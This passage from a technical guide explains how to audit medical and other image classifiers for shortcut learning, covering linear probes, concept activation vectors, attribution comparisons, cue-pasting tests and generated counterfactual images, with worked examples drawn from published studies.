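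Testing every neuron in a layer and keeping the best one inflates its score. If 512 neurons respond at random to 20 images with the cue and 20 without it, the best will typically reach an AUROC of about 0.78 by chance. With 1,000 images of each kind, it will reach only about 0.54. Choosing the neuron on one set of images and reporting its score on another avoids this inflation.

### Linear probes and concept activation vectors

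A network may encode a cue across many neurons, each of which responds only weakly. A linear probe is a classifier that combines these responses. It computes $w^\top a + b$ from a layer's activations $a$ and predicts that the cue is present if the result is above zero. Fitting the probe changes only $w$ and $b$, not the audited network. For image networks, Pahde and colleagues first take the maximum of each channel over all positions, so that the probe can detect a cue such as a ruler anywhere in the image.

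*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) uses the weights $w$ as a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in the activations that represents the cue. However, the direction that best detects a cue can differ from the direction in which the cue moves the activations. In the example below, a ruler adds 1 to neuron 1, and bright light adds 2 to both neurons.

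| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler, dim light | 1 | 0 |
| Ruler, bright light | 3 | 2 |
| No ruler, dim light | 0 | 0 |
| No ruler, bright light | 2 | 2 |

A classifier with weights (1, −1) can separate the two kinds perfectly, because subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 gives 1 with a ruler and 0 without. Rulers don't affect neuron 2, and its negative weight only cancels the lighting.

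The Pattern-CAV avoids this problem by using the covariance between the activations and the cue's label $t$, which is 1 for images with the cue and 0 for the others:

$$h^{\text{pat}} = \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2\, n}\sum_{x}\big(a(x) - \bar a\big)\big(t_x - \bar t\big)$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar t$ are averages over the $n$ images and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the label. For a yes-or-no label, the formula gives the average activation with the cue minus the average without it. In the example, that is (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0), which is what a ruler adds. The effect of lighting cancels because bright and dim images are equally common with and without the ruler.

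The Pattern-CAV is worse at detecting the ruler, though. Projected onto (1, 0), the dim image with a ruler scores 1 and the bright image without one scores 2, so the AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.75. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend using classifier weights to find images with a cue, and Pattern-CAVs to measure or remove the cue's effect.

The images should come from one class because averaging cancels only variation unrelated to the cue. In the earlier collection, melanomas made up 60 percent of the images with a ruler and 10 percent of those without. Suppose neuron 2 now responds to malignancy, with a melanoma adding 2 to it. Across the whole collection, the Pattern-CAV is (1, 2 × (0.60 − 0.10)) = (1, 1), so half of the supposed ruler direction comes from melanoma. Among melanomas alone, or benign lesions alone, it is (1, 0). True pairs also give (1, 0) when the classes are mixed, because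 every lesion appears once with a ruler and once without.

### Measuring sensitivity along the direction

With a direction $h$, the auditor can estimate how a small step along it would change a class score $f$:

$$S(x) = \nabla_a f(a(x)) \cdot h$$

The gradient lists how much the score would change per unit of each activation. In the lighting example, suppose the class score is the activation of neuron 2. The gradient is (0, 1), and the Pattern-CAV gives a sensitivity of 0, which is correct because a ruler doesn't affect neuron 2. The classifier weights (1, −1) give −1, which is a false alarm. If the score is instead half the sum of both neurons, the gradient is (0.5, 0.5), and a ruler raises the score by 0.5. The Pattern-CAV correctly gives 0.5, while the classifier weights wrongly give 0.

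TCAV, the method of Kim and colleagues, reduces the sensitivities to one number, the share of images with a positive $S(x)$. A share near 0.5 counts as no consistent influence. The score ignores the size of each sensitivity, so a model with a sensitivity of 0.001 on every image gets the same score as one with a sensitivity of 10.

Results from Pahde and colleagues suggest that the TCAV score is a poor guide to severity. They trained three ResNet50 models with planted shortcuts and added the shortcut to every test image. The table compares the drop in accuracy with the TCAV score's distance from 0.5.

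| Planted shortcut | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the shortcut in every image | TCAV distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black microscope border, skin | 87% | 28% | 0.17 |
| Timestamp, endoscopy | 97% | 62% | 0.30 |
| Brightness, chest X-ray | 81% | 44% | 0.33 |

The model with the largest drop had the TCAV score closest to the value that indicates no influence. Three models on three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but an auditor should not rank faults by TCAV score.

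A model can still rely on a cue when its measured sensitivity to that cue is zero. In another experiment, the researchers retrained a vision transformer with a penalty on its sensitivity to the timestamp's CAV, which reduced the average sensitivity from 0.45 to 0.00. Accuracy with a timestamp in every image stayed at 42 percent, compared with 93 percent on clean images. The model evidently still responded to the timestamp in some way that the CAV's single direction didn't capture.

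### Why a readable cue may be unused

The most common mistake in probing is to conclude that a model uses a cue because a probe can detect it. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on data in which sex or gender strongly predicted the label with models trained on data balanced as far as possible. For hair colour and chest X-rays, the biased training sets had 10,000 images, with only 25 in each of the two rare groups. The researchers then used a linear probe to predict sex or gender from the layer before the output.

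| Task | Network | Probe AUROC, biased model | Probe AUROC, balanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | ResNet50 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Blond hair | InceptionV3 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Fluid around the lungs, X-ray | ResNet50 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Fluid around the lungs, X-ray | InceptionV3 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Alzheimer's disease, MRI | ResNet50 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The balanced models had much better worst-group accuracy than the biased ones, but in four of the five rows the probe detected the attribute almost as well in both. Probe AUROC differed by more than 0.04 only for the InceptionV3 X-ray models. An auditor who rejected every model with a probe AUROC above 0.9 would have rejected both the balanced and the biased hair-colour models.

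A network that has learned to describe faces will probably represent features related to gender, even if its last layer gives them little weight. A high probe score therefore means only that the cue is available to later layers. A low score is more informative, but only about the layer and type of probe the auditor tried.

### Controls for a probe

A linear probe can fit its training images perfectly without learning a pattern that holds for other images. On a layer with 2,048 channels, the probe has 2,049 parameters, enough to fit almost any labelling of 500 images, even a random one. High accuracy on the training images is therefore not evidence that the layer encodes the cue. The auditor should shuffle the cue labels, refit the probe and confirm that it does no better than chance on held-out images.

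Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a stricter version for language models. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same in the training and test data, so a probe could succeed only by memorising individual words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. The equivalent for skin images is to give each patient a random label and include different photographs of the same patient in the training and test data. If a probe scores 95 percent on rulers and 90 percent on these random labels, it is good at recognising patients, and this may explain much of its score on rulers.

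Another control is to fit the same probe to an untrained network of the same design. A network with random weights still preserves a lot of information about an image, and overall brightness will often be easy to read from its activations. If the probe scores 0.97 on the untrained network and 0.98 on the trained one, the high score is little evidence of what the model learned in training. The model may still rely on the cue, since a network can use information that was easy to read before training.

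The auditor should also probe several layers. In a VGG16 model trained on chest X-rays, Pahde and colleagues detected pacemakers poorly from the fourth convolutional layer (AUROC 0.70) but well from the tenth (0.98). An auditor who probed only the fourth layer might have concluded that the model barely encoded pacemakers.

A probe can also show Clever Hans behaviour. If most of the ruler images come from one clinic, the probe may learn that clinic's lighting instead of the ruler and still score well on other images from the same clinic. The simplest way to check is to test the probe on images from a clinic whose images were not used to fit it.

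#### Removing the direction

The control that comes closest to testing use is to remove the direction from the activations and see whether the model's predictions change:

$$a' = a - \frac{a^\top h}{h^\top h}\,h$$

If the predictions change, the model was probably using something along $h$, although not necessarily the cue. If they don't, the model may still be using the cue, because a single removal can leave much of the information in place. In the lighting example, removing the classifier's direction (1, −1) moves the dim ruler image from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), while the dim image without a ruler stays at (0, 0). The two images still differ, so later layers could still use the ruler. Removing the Pattern-CAV (1, 0) moves both images to (0, 0).

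In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues addressed this by fitting a probe, removing its direction, and repeating both steps on what was left until no linear probe could recover the attribute. Each removal can also delete useful information. With only two neurons, a second removal would delete everything, including the lighting. *Amnesic Probing* (2021), by Elazar and colleagues, therefore compared the effect of removing these directions with the effect of removing the same number of random ones. The researchers tested language models and found that how accurately a probe could detect a property did not predict how much the model's performance fell when that property was removed.

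Achara and colleagues removed a single probe direction from their models, and the predictions hardly changed, even for the biased ones. This result alone would have wrongly suggested that the biased models did not rely on sex or gender, since the biased ResNet50 for hair colour got only about 21 percent of its worst group right. The researchers conclude that the reliance did not run through one linear direction.

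### From a few flagged images to a labelled collection

A probe can still be useful for finding images that contain the cue, whether or not the model relies on that cue. An outlier-based search may find a dozen images with rulers in a set of 25,000, but worst-group accuracy and many repairs require cue labels for the remaining images too. Delzer and Bender note that labelling by hand is often infeasible.

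Pahde and colleagues propose using the CAV to decide which images a person should look at. Each image gets a bias score, the projection of its activations onto the direction:

$$s_{\text{bias}}(x) = h^\top a(x)$$

The auditor fits a CAV to the few flagged images and a set of presumably clean ones, then ranks by bias score all the images labelled as clean. A person inspects the highest-ranked images and corrects any wrong labels. The auditor refits the CAV with the corrected labels and repeats the process until the labels stop changing.

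If a cue is a shortcut for one class but valid for another, the auditor can rank images by attribution scores instead of activations. Attribution scores are specific to a class, so an image ranks highly only if the cue contributed to that class's score.

#### How well the ranking worked

Pahde and colleagues tested the ranking using known labels for six artifacts in skin, endoscopy and chest X-ray images. Band-aids, rulers and pacemakers were already in the data, and they added the other three. The table shows results on unseen images for the third of four blocks in ResNet50 models. It also shows results for the best single neuron, which they chose using separate validation images.

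| Artifact | CAV: AUROC | CAV: average precision | Best neuron: AUROC | Best neuron: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid, skin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ruler, skin | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Microscope border, skin | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Timestamp, endoscopy | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Pacemaker, chest X-ray | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Brightness, chest X-ray | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

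Average precision better indicates how much work the annotator will have. It is the average, taken over every image with the cue, of the share of images up to that point in the ranking that have the cue. For a rare cue, average precision can be low even when the AUROC is high. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images have a pacemaker and are ranked 61st to 70th. The AUROC is 0.94, but the average precision is only 0.08, and the annotator has to look at 60 clean images before seeing the first pacemaker.

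The CAV beat the best neuron on most artifacts and layers. One exception was the fourth block of the X-ray model, where a single neuron found pacemakers with an average precision of 0.95, compared with 0.77 for the CAV. The best layer also depended on the artifact. In VGG16, the average precision for timestamps fell from 0.85 in the fourth convolutional layer to 0.43 in the thirteenth, while for pacemakers it rose from 0.16 to 0.82. There is little reason to test only one candidate, since an auditor can score every neuron and several CAVs in one pass.

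Some apparent errors were correct detections. Among the supposedly clean images with the highest scores, the researchers found rulers, pacemakers and a barely visible ink mark that earlier annotators had missed. The figures for real artifacts may therefore be slightly too low.

However, the researchers fitted these CAVs using the existing labels, which an auditor with a dozen flagged images wouldn't have. They describe the loop of correcting and refitting but don't measure how many images it finds or how much work it saves. The loop may also miss a blue ruler if all the flagged rulers are white, because the image would get a low score and nobody would look at it. The auditor can check for this by inspecting a random sample of low-ranked images. If a sample of 300 shows no rulers, at most about 1 percent of the low-ranked images have one, which could still be 200 images in a collection of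 20,000.

#### Locating the cue in the image

An auditor can use the same direction to locate the cue in an image. Pahde and colleagues ran layer-wise relevance propagation back to the pixels from the bias score instead of the class score. In the third block of ResNet50, 74 percent of the resulting relevance fell on the planted timestamp. The auditor can then cut the timestamp out and paste it into other images.

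For the microscope border, the share was 48 percent, and the thresholded map overlapped very little with the true region. The models responded to the edge of the black circle and ignored the rest of the black area. Poor overlap can therefore mean that a model represents a cue differently from how people would outline it.

### Comparing where three models look

The OSCAR method of Achara and colleagues tries to identify more directly what a model uses by comparing attribution maps instead of activations. It compares the audited model's maps with those of a model trained to predict the suspected attribute and a reference model trained for the original task on balanced data. If the audited model relies on gender to recognise blond hair, its maps should resemble the gender model's maps in ways that the reference model's maps do not explain.

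For each test image and each model, the software divides the attribution map into regions and ranks them by their average attribution. It then takes each region's median rank over all the images, which leaves one list of ranks per model. Let $\rho_{AS}$ be the correlation between the lists of the audited model and the attribute model, and let $\rho_{AR}$ and $\rho_{SR}$ be their correlations with the reference. The partial correlation is

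$$\rho_{AS\cdot R} = \frac{\rho_{AS} - \rho_{AR}\,\rho_{SR}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AR}^2)(1-\rho_{SR}^2)}}$$

Computing the partial correlation is the same as using linear regression to subtract what the reference explains from both lists, then correlating what remains. Suppose the audited model and the gender model have a correlation of 0.45. If their correlations with the reference are 0.9 and 0.5, the partial correlation is zero, because 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the reference explains all of the similarity. If the two models instead have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the reference, the partial correlation is 0.55/0.75 ≈ 0.73.

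For the heavily biased models, the partial correlations for hair colour were 0.96 to 0.97 with ResNet50 and 0.85 to 0.86 with InceptionV3. For chest X-rays they were 0.90 to 0.92 and 0.76 to 0.80 respectively, and for brain scans 0.89. How the image was divided made almost no difference. When the researchers added more exceptions to the training data, the partial correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and became negative for hair colour. The probe scores barely changed over the same range, except in the InceptionV3 X-ray models, so OSCAR was usually the better indicator of the shortcut's strength.

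Each region also gets a score for how much it contributed to the partial correlation. In the hair-colour models, the lower part of the face contributed most. In the ResNet50, giving less weight to such regions and more to regions linked to hair raised worst-group accuracy from 21 to 75 percent. Shuffled versions of the map of scores left it at 21 percent on average, so the original map had picked out regions that mattered for hair colour. For X-rays, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 26 to 30 percent in ResNet50 and slightly lowered it in InceptionV3.

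OSCAR tests significance by shuffling the regions 10,000 times and checking how often the shuffled data give an equally strong correlation. This treats regions as interchangeable, but neighbouring regions usually have similar attributions, so cutting the same heatmap into more pieces may make a result look more certain than it is. The method also assumes that the images are roughly aligned, so a median rank for the lower left corner is meaningful for cropped faces but much less so for photographs of birds.

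### Finding groups of images that share a shortcut

One median over all images can hide a shortcut that affects only some of them. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore compute the partial correlation separately for each image. If $z_{A,r}$ and $z_{S,r}$ are the standardised remainders for region $r$, after subtracting what the reference explains, the region contributes

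$$c_r = z_{A,r}\, z_{S,r}$$

The shortcut alignment score is the sum of these contributions over all $R$ regions, divided by $R - 1$. A second score, task alignment, swaps the roles of the attribute model and the reference. It is high when the audited model and the reference favour the same regions in ways that the attribute model doesn't explain.

The software keeps the positive contributions to both scores and sorts the images into eight groups with similar maps, using either k-means or non-negative matrix factorisation, which lets an image belong partly to several groups. These groups may not match those defined by class and shortcut. For chest X-rays, some shortcut maps highlighted the breast shadow, while the task maps highlighted the lungs. A highlighted region is not always one that the models relied on, because the product $c_r$ is also positive when both models rank a region lower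 than expected.

To test whether the groups help an auditor find errors, the researchers split each test set in half. They used one half to form the groups and measure each group's error rate, then used the results to rank the images in the other half by risk. A random 20 percent of the images would contain, on average, 20 percent of the errors. The table gives the percentage of errors found in the 20 percent of images with the highest risk, first for ResNet50 and then for a vision transformer. The last two columns give the same percentages when the images are ranked by a single alignment score instead.

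| Task and shortcut | Eight groups | High shortcut alignment | Low task alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, gender | 59 / 64 | 35 / 37 | 64 / 65 |
| Fluid around the lungs, sex | 40 / 57 | 25 / 28 | 43 / 61 |
| Landbird or waterbird, background | 74 / 48 | 37 / 30 | 80 / 46 |
| Tumour tissue, medical centre | 46 / 43 | 20 / 17 | 54 / 55 |
| Melanoma, image source | 32 / 40 | 19 / 21 | 35 / 44 |

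For hair colour with ResNet50, each half had 500 images and the model made about 65 errors. The 100 images with the highest risk contained about 39 of these errors, compared with 13 expected by chance. For melanoma, the 100 highest-risk images contained about 32 of 101 errors, a modest gain over the expected 20. An auditor with labelled images can find the errors directly, so the ranking is more useful for new images without labels. Once someone has measured each group's error rate, the ranking needs only the models' predictions and attribution maps.

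The simple task alignment score found more errors than the eight groups did in nine of the ten cases. The groups are therefore mainly useful for showing a person what the risky images have in common. Shortcut alignment alone did poorly, and for tissue and melanoma it was no better than chance. Errors seem to have been more common where the audited model differed from the reference than where it resembled the attribute model.

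For every suspected attribute, both methods require two extra models and enough images in the rare groups to train a roughly balanced reference. In all these experiments, the researchers knew the attribute and had strengthened its correlation with the label themselves. Both methods also depend on a sound reference. In the tissue data, the balanced ResNet50 still had a gap of 28 percentage points between its best and worst groups, compared with 40 for the audited model, so subtracting what the reference explained may have removed part of the shortcut too. This can't fully explain the poor result, because the transformer's reference had a gap of only 11 points and its shortcut alignment score was no better. Differences in staining between medical centres affect the entire image, so comparing regions does little to isolate the cue.

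## Testing whether decisions depend on the cue

An intervention test shows more directly than a probe or an attribution map whether a model relies on a cue. The hard part is changing only the cue. This is fairly easy for a ruler at the edge of a photograph but much harder for the angle at which an X-ray was taken.

### Pasting the cue in

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious score for this test. The auditor takes images that don't contain the cue $c$ and that the model $f$ does not assign to the suspect class $j$. The score is the share of them that switch to $j$ when the auditor adds the cue:

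$$SC_{c,j} = P\big[f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big]$$

Suppose an auditor pastes a ruler into 400 photographs of different patients' lesions, all of which the model had classified as benign. The model now classifies 348 of them as melanoma, so the score is 348/400 = 0.87. The 95 percent confidence interval is

$$0.87 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{400}} = 0.87 \pm 0.03$$

or about 0.84 to 0.90.

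Some images may have switched because of the pasting and not because of the ruler. As a control, the auditor pastes a patch of ordinary skin of the same size into the same place in each photograph. Suppose 20 images switch with the skin patch, and 16 of those also switched with the ruler. The difference between the two edits is then 0.87 − 0.05 = 0.82. Since both edits use the same photographs, the uncertainty depends on the images that switched with only one of them, here $b = 332$ with the ruler and $c = 4$ with the skin patch:

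$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 0.82 \pm 0.04$$

If the skin patch had switched 300 images, the pasting itself could account for most of the 0.87, and the auditor would need a better edit before concluding anything about rulers.

A pasted ruler can hide part of the lesion, which removes valid evidence, so the auditor should place it where there is only skin. Saving the edited file may compress the image a second time, so the auditor should re-save the unedited photographs in the same way. A model that relies on real rulers may not respond to a crude drawing of one, which would make a low score misleading, so rulers cut from real photographs are safer.

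#### Why a release decision needs its own cut-off

Adebayo and colleagues planted three shortcuts (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of these shortcuts, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three and for every class. They needed clear examples of both kinds to test explanation methods, including in a user study. The paper gives no reason for the exact thresholds.

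A model with a score of 0.5 is neither spurious nor normal by this standard, and a "normal" model can still do harm. Suppose a clinic photographs 2,000 benign lesions a year with a ruler beside them, and the model's score for rulers is 0.09. If real rulers have the same effect as pasted ones, they would cause false alarms for up to 180 patients a year. A cue that pushes predictions towards "benign", as band-aids may, would instead cause missed melanomas, which are worse than false alarms. The cut-off for release should therefore depend on how common the cue is and how much harm the resulting errors would do.

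### Swapping markers in COVID-19 X-rays

The spurious score counts only changes of class, so it can miss a large change in the model's output that doesn't quite cross the decision threshold. This happened in the audit reported in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020).

Early in the pandemic, many developers took their positive and negative chest X-rays from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. The researchers reproduced this problem with 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital. They also trained models on a second dataset, which they had expected to contain fewer shortcuts because all its images came from one region of Spain.

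Both sets of models did almost perfectly on held-out images from their own dataset. When DeGrave and colleagues tested them on the other dataset, the AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for one set and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other. The models lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing.

The researchers considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better on the outside images. Some patients in the Spanish data had tested positive without visible signs of the disease, but the drop remained when the researchers counted only X-rays in which a radiologist had noted such signs.

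Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, and the markers that label the body's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the positive and negative sources. To test whether this difference mattered, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. They also moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive ones. For comparison, they repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size.

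| Edit | Log odds of COVID-19 before | After | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative image, marker from positive image | −13.86 | −0.01 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Positive image, marker from negative image | 10.00 | 4.37 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image, shoulders moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | 4 of 1,000 |

The counts in the last column follow from the reported p-values. If $r$ of $n$ random patches have a larger effect than the real edit, then

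$$p = \frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

so four patches in 1,000 give 5/1,001, or about 0.005.

Log odds of −13.86 correspond to a probability of about one in a million, and −0.01 to just under 50 percent. The marker therefore multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million, but the image would still be classified as negative at a 50 percent threshold. The other two edits didn't change the class either, so the spurious score would have been zero. An auditor with access to the model's scores should report the average change in log odds as well as the share of images that switch class.

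The table covers individual images, and the p-values compare each edit only with other patches in the same images. These p-values are good evidence that the markers and shoulders affected these predictions, but an auditor would have to repeat the test on many images to find out how often this happens.

Some differences between sources affect the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, another public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. An auditor can test whether a model relies on sharpness by slightly sharpening or blurring every image, although strong blurring would also hide signs of disease.

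### Removing or masking the cue

The reverse test removes the cue from images that already contain it. Its advantage is that the rulers are real, but the auditor has to replace them with something. A black box is unusual in itself, and the model may respond to it. The choice of filling also matters, as it did for the padding around the aeroplane photographs. The auditor should try at least two fillings, and mask an equal area elsewhere in the image as a control.

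Masking a cue is more likely to remove valid evidence than pasting one in. Masking a ruler that touches a lesion may hide part of the lesion's border, and a mask over the diaphragm in a chest X-ray could also cover the base of the lungs, where fluid collects. In such cases, a fall in the score is only weak evidence that the model relies on the cue.

Removing a cue can also seem to have no effect even when the model relies on it. Suppose a ruler always adds 2 to the log odds of melanoma. Pasting one into an image with log odds of −1 raises them to 1, and the prediction switches. Erasing one from an image with log odds of 5 lowers them to 3, and the prediction stays the same. The ruler changes the log odds by the same amount in both tests, but a count of switched predictions would include only the first.

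If a model responds to either a ruler or an ink mark, erasing one from an image that has both may barely change the model's output, because it can still respond to the other. When suspected cues often appear together, the auditor should remove each one separately and then all of them at once.

### Swapping the background

To test whether a model relies on backgrounds, the auditor can cut a bird out of its photograph and paste it into another scene. Cutting and pasting can itself lower accuracy, so the auditor needs two versions of each image, one with a new background of the same kind as the original and one with a background of a different kind.

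Suppose a model recognises 95 percent of waterbirds in the original photographs, 90 percent when the auditor cuts the birds out and pastes them onto a different water background, and 60 percent when the auditor pastes them onto a forest background. Cutting and pasting accounts for 5 points of the 35-point drop, and the change from water to forest accounts for the other 30.

The cut-outs need checking by eye. A rim of the old background left around the bird would make the model look less dependent on the background than it is. Birds that stood in water may have lost their feet, which are valid evidence. The bird may also be lit from the wrong side or far too large for the scene. If this happens only in the forest scenes, comparing them with the water scenes won't correct for it.

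Auditors can also show the model empty scenes. If it classifies nearly every empty lake as a waterbird, it has learned to associate lakes with waterbirds. This is weaker evidence than moving the birds, because a two-class model must output one of its classes and may rely on the background only when the image contains no bird.

### Generating counterfactual images

Some cues, such as lighting or a patient's age, can't be cut out of an image or pasted into it. To test these, the auditor can use a generative model to produce a counterfactual image, a version of the original that differs in one way. The generative model can search for any change that alters the audited model's output, or it can change a feature the auditor specifies.

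#### Letting the generator find the change

The skin-lesion audit by DeGrave and colleagues used the first approach to generate the benign and malignant versions that two dermatologists compared.

The generator was part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell generated images from real ones. Training minimised a weighted sum of three penalties:

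$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{real}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} + \lambda_{\text{output}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \lambda_{\text{cycle}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cycle}}$$

The first penalty is high if the discriminator identifies the image as generated, and the second is high if the classifier's output misses its target. The third keeps the changes small, because it is high if the generator can't turn the new image back into the original. The researchers lowered its weight from 100, the value in an earlier version of the method, to 3 so that people could see the differences.

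They also corrected a flaw that would have caused false alarms. In the earlier version, the discriminator compared each generated image with real images that had similar classifier scores. If malignant-looking lesions often had rulers beside them, the generator might add rulers even if the classifier did not use them. The new discriminator compared generated images with all real ones, which removed this reason to add irrelevant features.

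The researchers trained ten generators, one for each of five classifiers on each of two image collections. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card. The researchers discarded image pairs that did not fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold or had visible flaws, which left 100 dermoscopic and 92 ordinary photographs. The two dermatologists did not know which classifier a pair came from or which image was meant to look malignant. They needed about half an hour for 20 pairs.

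This revealed cues that few people would have thought to list. Hair on the surrounding skin usually made the classifiers more likely to label dermoscopic images benign. More textured skin had the same effect on ModelDerm and the smartphone app Scanoma. Pinker skin shifted some classifiers' predictions towards benign and others' towards malignant.

Colour is easy to change without a generator, so the researchers could check the last finding directly. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and recorded the classifiers' outputs. DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, scored pinker images as more benign, and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as the generated pairs had suggested. The largest change in any classifier's output was a fall of 0.17, for DeepDerm. This strongly supports the finding about colour, but the researchers had no reliable way to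 edit most other features, such as pigment patterns, one at a time.

How often a feature differs between the paired images is also a poor measure of its importance, because it depends on how common the feature is and how easily the dermatologists notice it. DeGrave and colleagues warn that the method reveals little about rare features, such as patches stuck to the skin. The generators may have mixed up skin tone and lighting, so the audit couldn't establish which of the two led the classifiers to treat darker surrounding skin as a sign of malignancy. This kind of generator has to be trained using the classifier's responses, which in this audit required access to the classifier's weights.

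#### Changing a named feature

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) used the second approach in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* to test classifiers for effusion, or fluid around the lungs. X-rays can pass through the chest from front to back or back to front. Patients too ill to stand usually get the front-to-back view, so the view can become a shortcut for effusion. The researchers introduced a correlation between view and effusion at ten strengths, trained a classifier at each, and generated versions of the test images with the view switched.

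Switching the view changed 11 percent of the effusion predictions with no planted correlation and 47 percent with the strongest one. The AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers, so ordinary testing gave little sign of the growing reliance on the view.

The 47 percent probably overstates the reliance on view. A separate classifier recognised the new view in 99.6 percent of the edited images, but its effusion prediction matched the original label in only 72.6 percent. Some of the mismatches may be that classifier's errors, but the edits may also have added or removed signs of effusion. The 36-point rise is therefore better evidence than the 47 percent alone, because the edits presumably altered signs of effusion to a similar degree at every setting.

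An auditor with a single model has no such series to compare. The auditor can instead run each image through the generator without changing any feature and count how many predictions change. This check serves the same purpose as the patch of skin in the ruler test, although it won't reveal damage that occurs only when the view changes.

#### How well diffusion models edit X-rays

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise in many small steps. The generator in the view test used a related technique called flow matching. Xing and colleagues also tested several diffusion-based editors on adding or removing effusion in 1,000 chest X-rays. The table gives the results, as measured by separate classifiers.

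| Editor | Effusion changed as intended | Original view kept | Original sex kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, a general editor, with text prompts | 78% | 75% | 68% |
| RadEdit, an X-ray editor, with a mask of the area to edit | 57% | 99.5% | 97% |
| RadEdit, adapted to take named features instead of text | 68% | 100% | 98% |

SDXL changed the effusion most often, but in about a third of the images the patient's apparent sex also changed. If a model's prediction changed after such an edit, the auditor could not tell which difference had caused it. The RadEdit versions kept the rest of the image much better but often failed to make the requested change, which would make a model look less sensitive than it is.

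Small objects are also hard to edit. When Xing and colleagues used their own generator to add or remove medical devices, the edit succeeded in about 73 percent of images. An auditor can use a separate classifier to discard failed edits, but should report how many failed, since the remaining images may be the ones that were easy to edit.

Data requirements are becoming less of an obstacle. The researchers adapted a generator already trained on other chest X-rays, using only 5 percent of the new collection's training data, and it switched the view successfully in 99.3 percent of images. A generator trained from scratch on the same data succeeded in 68.4 percent. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) also addresses generating counterfactuals at scale for large pretrained models. Developers can also retrain models on generated images, as in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in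 Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025).

### Testing on images where cue and class are unlinked

A balanced test set of real images, like the one that exposed Delzer and Bender's tissue classifier, avoids the problem of unnatural edits. But images with the cue can still differ from the others in other ways. Suppose a model raises false alarms for 30 percent of benign lesions with a ruler and 10 percent of those without. The ruler may cause the difference, but dermatologists also tend to measure the lesions that worry them, which are harder to classify. If erasing the rulers lowers the 30 percent to 25, the rulers account for only about 5 points of the 20-point difference, provided the erasing worked. The two tests have different weaknesses, so it is worth running both.

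In the COVID-19 audit, some possible shortcuts carried over to new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. Shoulder position also differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. Some of the models' remaining accuracy on outside images may therefore have come from shortcuts, and the researchers concluded that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease.

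### Retraining with more or less of an attribute

Attributes such as age raise a further difficulty because age affects the risk of many diseases. A model may use age as a doctor would, or may rely on it so heavily that it performs poorly on patients of an atypical age. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) therefore examine how a model's performance and fairness change when it encodes the attribute more or less strongly.

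They trained networks to detect effusion and gave each a second output that predicted the patient's age. The layers shared by the two outputs, with weights $\theta$, learned from both:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{disease}} + \lambda\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{age}}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. A positive $\lambda$ pushes the network to represent age more clearly, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes it to discard information about age. The researchers trained five networks with each of 25 values of $\lambda$, 125 in all. They then measured how well a linear probe could predict age from each network and how unfair the network was.

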